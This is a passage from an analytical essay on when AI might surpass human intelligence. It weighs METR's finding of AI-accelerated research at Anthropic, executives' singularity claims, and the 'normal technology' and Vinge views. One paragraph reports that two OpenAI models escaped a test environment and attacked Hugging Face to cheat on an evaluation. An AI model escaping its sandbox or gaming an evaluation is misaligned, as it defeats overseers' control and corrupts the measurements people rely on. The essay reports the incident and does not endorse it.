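The filtered model gives the earliest date and deserves the least weight. Filtering keeps only the few simulations that match the observation, and it discards nearly all of those the authors had considered realistic in August. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company by September 2026. When the authors also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth. The authors say they don't yet know why their model was wrong, and if its structure is at fault, filtering can't correct the forecast.

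A surprising result is also a reason to question the measurement. Suppose someone had accepted Kokotajlo's 4%, and that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if the true figure were lower. The chance that the speed-up is real would then rise from 4% to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%, which is still far from certain. Anthropic's earlier estimates justify a probability above 25%. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks nobody should have been surprised, since the company had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before. But Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these trends closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's range still includes the top of that forecast.

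### Can AI do the research alone?

All of METR's measurements come from people working with AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. A SAR must work without people, so tests of AI working alone are the most direct evidence of how far off it is.

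Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts to have AI do research alone and finds problems with both research taste and execution.

Those findings are only weak evidence against the filtered model, in which AI typically has a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Four attempts are a small sample, and the paper came out in January, before Claude Mythos Preview and later models.

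Other results are more favourable to the early dates. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on pure optimisation problems, although the models often fail at complex debugging. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is direct evidence that research taste is improving, but only on short decisions that somebody had already framed. Inventing a method takes a long series of such decisions, with few early signs of whether they are right.

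### Too few chips for the experiments

The other main argument against a fast takeoff is that the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models and most of the rest for experiments. If a company can run ten large experiments a month, an AI that proposes a thousand doesn't help unless it also picks better ones.

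How much this slows progress depends on how far researchers can substitute thought for experiments, and nobody has measured that well. Cunningham and colleagues describe the best attempt, which used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, as inconclusive. They would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. METR saw no sign that chips, data or ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

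Good algorithms may depend on large amounts of computing power. Research cited in the paper finds that pretraining methods have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case where new methods help only companies with enough chips to use them, an AI with a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of useful discoveries, however intelligent it was.

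AI can also speed up only the parts of the work it is good at. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in training a model, and AI cuts what one of them needs to a tenth. Total computation falls to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if that process needed no computation at all, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary gains "growth spurts", and they would look like the start of an explosion until the other process limited further progress. A growth spurt could produce everything METR observed at Anthropic.

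More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and so could ease a shortage of them. That loop could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not. The acceleration would be slower than a software-only one, because factories and power stations take years to build, and it would be easier to obstruct. Local opposition, for example, led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

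These limits matter more for TED-AI than for the SAR. Programming and algorithm design have answers that a computer can check, so AI could become superb at them while improving slowly at work that needs different data or has no clear score. In the paper's equations, this narrow acceleration can sustain itself without a matching rise in the broader abilities that the rest of the economy uses. The AI Futures Project's model converts skill at AI research into general ability, but the group calls that conversion "very rough". Its odds of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 therefore depend on a step that has far less evidence behind it than the 2027 date for a SAR does.

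## Company leaders' dates and the claim that the singularity has begun

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. AI company executives see such data all the time, and several have given dates for when AI will surpass human intelligence. In 2026, some of them said the singularity had already begun.

### The leaders' dates

Anthropic made the most specific prediction. In March 2025, when it published its recommendations for the US government's AI plan, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and completes tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. This is roughly TED-AI, except that its developer could also run millions of copies,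 each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt found that the prediction was worded more strongly in some documents than in others. Amodei's original essay said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The formal submission to the government said it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Only the accompanying blog post said "we expect". Amodei has since moved his date later, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts how forecasters' views have changed, using the same definition of AGI for all of them.

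Other leaders have been less specific about what their dates refer to. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. Altman also expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, and some of his rivals expected it sooner. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has named a narrower target, automated AI research by March 2028, but he called it an internal goal and said the dates could be quite wrong.

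Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", but gave no year. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out his reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in a school mathematics contest, which demand more raw ability than most people's jobs do. Models still lacked context, specialist knowledge and practical skill, but two years of work on those weaknesses made them good at coding and acting as agents. *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Wang argues that intelligence no longer holds AI back in any field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also considers AI research much less intellectually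 demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects AI to automate it (ETV Bharat, 2026).

Wang's argument assumes that work which is easier for people is also easier for AI. But a mathematician can check a proof line by line, whereas a research programme takes months of decisions with little feedback. Another large gap in the argument is that experiments need chips, whose supply is one of the main reasons to doubt a fast takeoff.

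### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026 that the singularity had begun, adding, "This is the moment." Musk wrote much the same on X, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Musk had been saying so since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Hassabis speaks more cautiously of "the foothills of the singularity", and Amodei prefers "the AI exponential". The Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the singularity to 1 January 2026.

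Altman's claim that the singularity has begun is hard to test because his June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", describes it as a continuous exponential curve with no decisive moment, in which people soon treat each new ability as routine. He wrote that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026 and robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027 (Fortune, 2025). AI's mathematical discoveries this year bear out the first prediction. But if the robots are late, Altman can still say that the curve is rising.

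A few days before the podcast came out, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident didn't show a singularity, since the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. In a singularity, he would expect AI to choose its own goals and sustain itself. None of the three usual meanings of the term requires that independence, since the machines Good described, for example, could design ever better successors while doing what their owners asked.

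A more relevant objection, from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), is that AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. The claim that it can't make itself smarter now looks too strong. METR's evidence suggests that AI is already responsible for much of the recent speed-up in its own development, although people still set the research goals and check the results.

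### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that the singularity is under way, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He told the audience that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". In his preface to the published text, he makes the slightly milder claim that it is in its "early stages".

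Clark notes that good ideas are getting harder to find, so countries need ever more researchers to keep progress steady. Training a small group of specialists takes 10 or 15 years, but a company with enough chips can copy an AI researcher at once. Clark imagines the world's ten million scientists directing a billion virtual ones. He regards frontier science as a test of creativity, one of the last abilities AI seemed to lack. An AI that passes this test should do well in many other fields, including AI research, which could have "an explosive effect on innovation".

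His evidence is mostly about what AI can now do. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. AI has contributed core insights to long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely. Often the same model can do all of these. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, it rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%.

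Clark's most striking example is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the organizers looked into its mistakes, the model's responses still described some of the experts' answers as wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their own calculations, and the score rose to 98 percent (49 out of 50).

These results show that AI can do difficult scientific work, but Clark's definition concerns the pace of science as a whole, which he doesn't measure. He warns that many new drugs would be of little use if only a handful could be tested. His newsletter contains evidence on both sides. In *Import AI 482*, he describes a test in which agents design heating experiments using a simulator that may be wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their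 default settings. But an earlier issue reports that Astra correctly answered 53.6% of questions about what pictures and videos imply, such as whether another book would fit in a bookcase, compared with 93.1% for people.

The lecture also cites Anthropic's modelling, which suggests that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a wide range of tasks alone and businesses adopt it quickly. Reaching that level from about $31 trillion in 2025 would take growth of a little over 7% a year, or nearer 5% after inflation if the $44 trillion includes inflation. Georgieva (2026), the IMF's head, had published a far smaller estimate two days earlier in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*. She expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would leave output about 5% higher than otherwise. The US economy normally grows by 2 or 3%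 a year after inflation, so data from the next few years should show which estimate is closer. Even the growth in Clark's scenario is slower than China's was over several decades, and economists described China's growth without discarding their models.

### What would make the claim true

Whether the singularity has begun depends on what the word means, and the company leaders use it differently. Altman describes a gradual curve, which fits the sense of accelerating change. Wang's argument, that AI able to do AI research leads to AI that improves itself, is close to Good's. Musk's reason, that "AI is already superhuman at many things", sounds like Vinge's event horizon but sets a much lower bar, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

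Clark's argument is about accelerating change, although he quotes Vinge and called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon". He must not think the future is unforeseeable in the strong sense, since he spends much of the lecture advising governments on which laboratories and robots they will soon need.

If "singularity" means accelerating change, the claim that it has begun is probably true of AI development at Anthropic, based on METR's evidence, but unproven for science in general. In Vinge's sense, the claim is false so far, because no AI matches the best people at virtually everything. In Good's sense, nobody knows, because the data can't yet show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Evidence from 2026 alone can't settle the claim, because if the speed-up fades after a year, it wasn't the start of an explosion. No measurement could show that the singularity began on 1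 January rather than 1 March.

None of these speakers has said what would make him withdraw the claim. Clark comes closest by calling a massive acceleration in scientific advances attributable to AI a "hallmark" of the singularity, but he doesn't say how large the acceleration must be.

His other forecasts are easier to check. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, he predicted at Oxford in May 2026 that AI would help people make a Nobel-level discovery within 12 months, that companies run entirely by AI would earn substantial revenue within 18 months, and that two-legged robots would assist tradespeople within two years. He also expected AI to be able to design its own successors by 2028.

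In October he brought the last of these forward. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. One reason was TasteVal, a benchmark on which models design and interpret experiments for eight AI research tasks. According to Clark, the models' skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and the best model gets 2.3 times as much out of each unit of computing power as human experts do, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The benchmark supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can pick a good one.

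### How Greenblatt made a loose forecast checkable

Greenblatt's analysis of Anthropic's prediction gives it observable criteria and a deadline, which the singularity claims lack. He def ​ined "powerful AI" as AI that can do virtually all AI research without people, the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. It need not do all of this at once, because there might not be enough chips. He counts the prediction as failed if AI clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic hadn't stated a probability, so he assumed that "we expect" meant about 50%.

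He also worked out which milestones to expect along the way by shortening the AI 2027 scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | What AI should be doing at an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Making research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completing one-day engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Making them almost 3 times as fast and usually completing two-week tasks |
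| September 2026 | Making them about 5 times as fast and usually completing tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Doing virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Doing virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Meeting the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and expected December 2026 to look like the first row. METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by then. He also thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and that powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering.

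Some of this has happened faster than Greenblatt expected. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours in May, and by Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's estimate, AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by about 70% by October. But AI is well behind the schedule in the table. In October, when it should have been completing tasks of many months, OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Greenblatt wrote the schedule with Anthropic in mind, and OpenAI's research tasks differ somewhat from engineering, but the shortfall is too large for these differences to explain.

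Redwood Research reports that by April 2026, Greenblatt had raised his chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. That is an easier milestone with a later deadline, so it doesn't replace his 6% estimate. He had also said in advance that if events in June 2026 matched the schedule, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%, with even odds by the start of 2031.

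### Should insiders be believed?

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. Even so, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does.

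But people with access to the same systems still expect different dates. When Greenblatt wrote his analysis, he knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Insiders' knowledge is also mostly about the present. They can see how much AI helped with last month's research, but not whether progress will slow before AI can do the research alone.

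Leaders also have reasons to give early dates. Investors pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work, and governments listen to people who seem to know what is coming. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November, a month after Clark's lecture. Clark also urged governments to build the laboratories and robots that AI would use, which would increase demand for his company's products.

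Some of what these leaders say seems to go against their interests. Clark told the Oxford students that humanity would do better to slow down, and Wang says AI companies should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. But the White House has accused Anthropic of scaremongering to win regulation that would strengthen its position, and Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, observed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop.

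A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, though it may still be true. Suppose a company leader would announce the singularity 90% of the time if it had begun and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who thought the odds were even before the announcement should be only 60% confident afterward that it had begun. Figures that make a company's product look worse deserve more weight, because the company has less reason to invent them. Naam bases his case for slower progress on such figures, using the success rates that OpenAI and Google have released for their own agents at work.

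## The view that there is no single point to date

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor don't think there is a line AI will cross after which the world is different. Most of the company leaders expect such a line, though they disagree about the year and about whether it has already come. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. If they are right, asking when AI will surpass human intelligence is like asking what year electricity arrived. The answer could be when the first generators were built, or decades later, when owners redesigned their factories around electric power.

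### Four stages, four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from research to economic change into four stages. The table shows them for software engineering, one of the fields where adoption has gone furthest.

| Stage | In software engineering | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models learn to write code | Research and computing power |
| Products | Companies build coding agents around the models | Making a model reliable enough to use |
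| Early adoption | Programmers try the agents and learn which ways of working hold up | Users' skills and habits |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise, perhaps writing their own software instead of buying it | Management, training and law |

A company can produce a better model in months, but that directly speeds up only the first stage. Products take longer, partly because a capable model may be unreliable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes an agent that scores 70% on a benchmark. If it succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can hand it those tasks, but if it fails at random three times in ten on any task, someone has to check all its work. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

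Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity came, factory owners tried to replace the steam engine with it and keep everything else the same, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it, so they could lay out the factory around an assembly line. A better generator would hardly have sped this up. The new layout changed how they hired and trained people, and required new labour laws.

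In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Narayanan uses programmers as his test case. He estimates that coding is only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, checking it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut coding time to nothing and the other work took as long as before, engineers would get 1.5 times as much done. Narayanan says AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

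Mounk objects that slow-moving companies need not determine the pace of change, because somebody could start new ones designed around AI. Narayanan's answer in his lecture is partly political. He considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, even if the AI behaves well, and wants governments to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI systems. Their estimate of "decades" is therefore partly a forecast of what people will choose to allow. Clark expects companies run entirely by AI to earn substantial revenue by late 2027, which assumes that people will allow such companies to operate.

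### No milestone in the laboratory

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion proves that the builders have succeeded, and its effects are immediate. They argue that AGI has neither property. OpenAI's 2018 definition, for instance, requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test can show that AI meets the definition. They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

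In a lecture to a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He takes it seriously and asks the audience to suppose that a company achieves it within a year. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies any other, whereas many in the field assume that AGI and superintelligence would follow almost automatically from self-improvement. Explorers far out at sea, he says, can call a group of islands by one name, but as they get close they need to know which island they are approaching.

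Even self-improvement has a weak and a strong version. A program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps those that work has, in a sense, built its own successor, and such programs have existed for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI would be a far larger achievement. Narayanan thinks economically transformative AI already exists, because today's models would transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. Superintelligence would face limits that more thinking could not remove. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, so if an AI designed a cancer drug in 2028, most patients would wait until about 2040 for it unless regulators changed the rules.

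Narayanan is right that no dimension logically implies another, but a forecaster needs to know whether one makes another likely. AI that did all AI research would very probably make products more reliable, and unreliability is the barrier he discusses at most length. His evidence on creativity has also aged quickly. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great human feats of connecting unrelated fields, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow domains such as Erdős problems. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He could answer that a proof is easy to check, unlike most creative work.

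His team's test of AI research supports his view better. The team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that researchers have written up but not published, so the agents can't look up the answer and the researchers can judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they test the judgment that benchmarks with fixed answers leave out.

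### Is the feedback too weak?

Narayanan says his framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, breaks the pattern. The futurist Ramez Naam argues no such break is near. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and accepts that it is already superhuman in domains where a computer can check the answers, such as chess and formal mathematics.

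Part of his evidence comes from the companies' own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. A chart from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none by itself. Fully autonomous research would require an AI to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

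The results of OpenAI's models on short tasks are a poor guide to when they will manage long ones, because the models evidently recover from some of their mistakes. If an AI had an 80% chance of completing each 15-minute step of a task, roughly the level of OpenAI's models, and one failure ruined the whole task, it would complete 17% of two-hour tasks (0.8⁸) and 3% of four-hour tasks (0.8¹⁶). By October, OpenAI's models were completing nearly half of the tasks that were two to four hours long.

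Naam's other main argument is that AI research has diminishing returns. His October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, extends this to large groups of agents. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents often produces answers faster but does much less to help the group solve harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. He acknowledges that there is little data.

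The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view in a passage quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI suddenly became excellent at, because it rewards persistence and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, and researchers can check the results. An automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work a week. How many more discoveries that produces depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, and he and Naam disagree about that.

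Naam's estimate is also much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose central figures imply that the feedback needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. His argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating has since weakened, because METR found in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. His conclusion could still be correct, since people were directing that research. If so, AI would keep improving rapidly without ever taking off, and forecasters could predict only the dates on which it passes particular tests.

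### Smith's "little local Singularities"

Smith, who published both of Naam's posts on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and thinks people should argue about something else. If an intelligence explosion is possible, he argues, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from, say, 2032 to 2037. He also finds it unclear how an explosion would differ from what is already happening, since AI went in three years from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion.

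Smith also doubts that smoothly improving AI would produce smoothly rising output. A technology usually does little for an industry until it becomes good enough to be worth buying. Productivity then rises quickly for a short time, in bursts Smith calls "little local Singularities", and levels off. Economists have found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines.

How fast the whole economy grows depends on how closely the bursts are spaced. Suppose an economy has 100 equally large industries, and AI eventually doubles output per worker in each. If the bursts are spread evenly over 30 years, productivity grows by about 2.3% a year, which looks like ordinary growth. If they all fall within five years, it grows by about 15% a year, which most people would call a singularity. So the explosion matters more to the date than Smith allows. It could carry AI past many industries'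 thresholds at nearly the same time, turning a long series of local dates into something close to a single date.

### Uneven abilities

Asking when AI will surpass human intelligence treats intelligence as a single quantity, with a single human level to exceed. AI's abilities are too uneven to measure that way. Systems that prove famous theorems can still get simple questions about pictures wrong.

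Google researchers led by Kelly measured such failures in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

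Because the researchers started from known failures, these scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that models have persistent blind spots. A model that made random errors on 3% of its attempts would get 86% of questions right five times in a row. But the errors are concentrated in vision, which suggests that many of them have a common cause.

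AI is better at some skills than others, so the date it surpasses humans depends on which skills count. Suppose AI surpasses the best people at proving theorems in 2026, at running a research group in 2032 and at plumbing in 2045. A forecaster who requires one impressive skill would say 2026, and one who requires all three would say 2045. One who averages the skills could get almost any year in between by changing the weights. HLMI requires every task, so its date in this example would be 2045.

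If AI eventually matches people at every skill, there will still be a date when it matches the last one. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute reduces to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can. He sees no reason why it won't, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train the next model on the recordings. The high single-try scores on Google's test fit his view. Training on recordings should work best for tasks where a recording shows what good work looks like. It is less promising for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

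### What the 2026 economy shows

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the economy should change slowly even while AI improves fast. Smith described that combination in July in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* He wrote that AGI or superintelligence, whatever one calls it, "is certainly here", but that people were living much as before and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier.

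Official figures since then are mixed. Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is fast, and the government had revised the figure up partly because of business investment in AI infrastructure. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it proves useful, so this growth partly reflects what companies spend on AI.

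Output per hour worked is a better test of whether AI is replacing labour, because it will jump if firms need fewer people to produce the same output. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth is at the low end of its range over the past two years and shows no sign of a transformation.

The split of income points the other way. The International Business Times (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Widespread automation would lower that share, but higher profits for other reasons would too, so the share alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

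These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the American economy, but they are a weak test of forecasts for the next few years. A forecaster who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 has no reason to expect a productivity boom in 2026. Small gains would also be hard to detect. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cites older estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in 3.5% of their hours, total output per hour would have risen by 3.5%, probably over several years. People surely use it more now, but by the same arithmetic, a tool can be popular and powerful long before it has a visible effect on national statistics.

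### Dating a gradual change

Slow change in the economy doesn't rule out sudden change inside a laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal-technology essay, contrasts that essay with the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchange between research and real use. Narayanan defended that view against Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, arguing that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations. Cotra asked whether it might instead learn from tasks where data are easy to collect, then transfer the skill to other work.

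Narayanan's speed limit is weakest in AI research, however, where an explosion would start, because the AI company is itself the real organisation in which its agents can learn on the job, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. METR's finding about Anthropic is the best evidence so far that a laboratory can speed up while the rest of the economy doesn't. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that a few days earlier Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It also relays a sceptic's objection that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

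Kapoor and Narayanan concede that self-improvement could bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if adoption stays slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI isn't continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects arrive gradually at first. But a change inside a laboratory may also be hard to date. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from early 2026, predicts that companies will automate their research almost entirely out of public view, and probably not in one recognisable event.

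A change with no decisive moment can still be dated, but doing so takes a stated threshold and usually some hindsight. Historians usually place the start of Britain's industrial revolution around 1760, though no single event that year began it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that annual growth during it averaged below 3%. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who finds the term "AGI" almost useless, recommends that anyone predicting a sharp change name the milestone they expect to trigger it and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research.

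The choice of threshold matters more when change is slow. If productivity growth climbed steadily from 2% to 10% a year over two decades, a 4% threshold would date the transformation to year five and a 6% threshold to year ten. If the climb took two years, the dates would be six months apart. A slow transition makes any single year less informative, but forecasting is still possible. Narayanan, for example, expects that people will have fundamentally reorganised work around AI a couple of decades from now, which points to the mid-2040s, about when Kurzweil expects the singularity.

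## Vinge and Miller: is the date unpredictable, or what follows it?

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Vernor Vinge did not doubt that the singularity is a single event that can be dated. He is best known for arguing that it is unpredictable, but he meant that nobody can foresee life after it, and he gave a date for it in the same essay. The economist James D. Miller holds a similar combination of views, and he also explains how beliefs about the aftermath could change the date.

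### Vinge's argument and his date

In 1993, Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

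Like Good, Vinge expected a smarter-than-human intelligence to create still better successors, and he compared the resulting speed-up with the earlier jump from animals to humans. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection can test changes on living creatures, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. He argued that minds that did this much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, and that forecasts based on human history would stop working.

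His evidence for that last step was the experience of science-fiction writers like himself. They had once set their most fantastic inventions millions of years ahead, but now, when they extrapolated carefully, they soon ran into an "opaque wall" across the future. In his 1983 *Omni* article, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge had called it a stone wall and placed it "not very far down the road". If the singularity is like a wall, people can estimate when they will reach it even though they can't see what lies beyond it.

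Even Vinge thought he could predict a little of what would follow the singularity. He expected superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

Vinge also had reasons to be unsure of the date. In August 1992, the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of those present thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap would close in 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 50, so sufficient hardware might arrive in 2007 or in 2042. Vinge thought that with the larger gap there might never be a singularity, because chip design would become too complex for people before machines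 were clever enough to take it over, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

He also expected the event that triggered the singularity to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. This is compatible with a 25-year window, just as a ski patrol can know that a slope will probably avalanche this week without knowing which skier will set it off.

### Four combinations of when and what

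The table gives an example of each way in which the timing and the consequences of an event can be foreseeable or not.

| | Consequences foreseeable | Consequences not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Date foreseeable | A solar eclipse | A close election on a fixed date |
| Date not foreseeable | A bomb set off by radioactive decay | A chance remark that starts a war |

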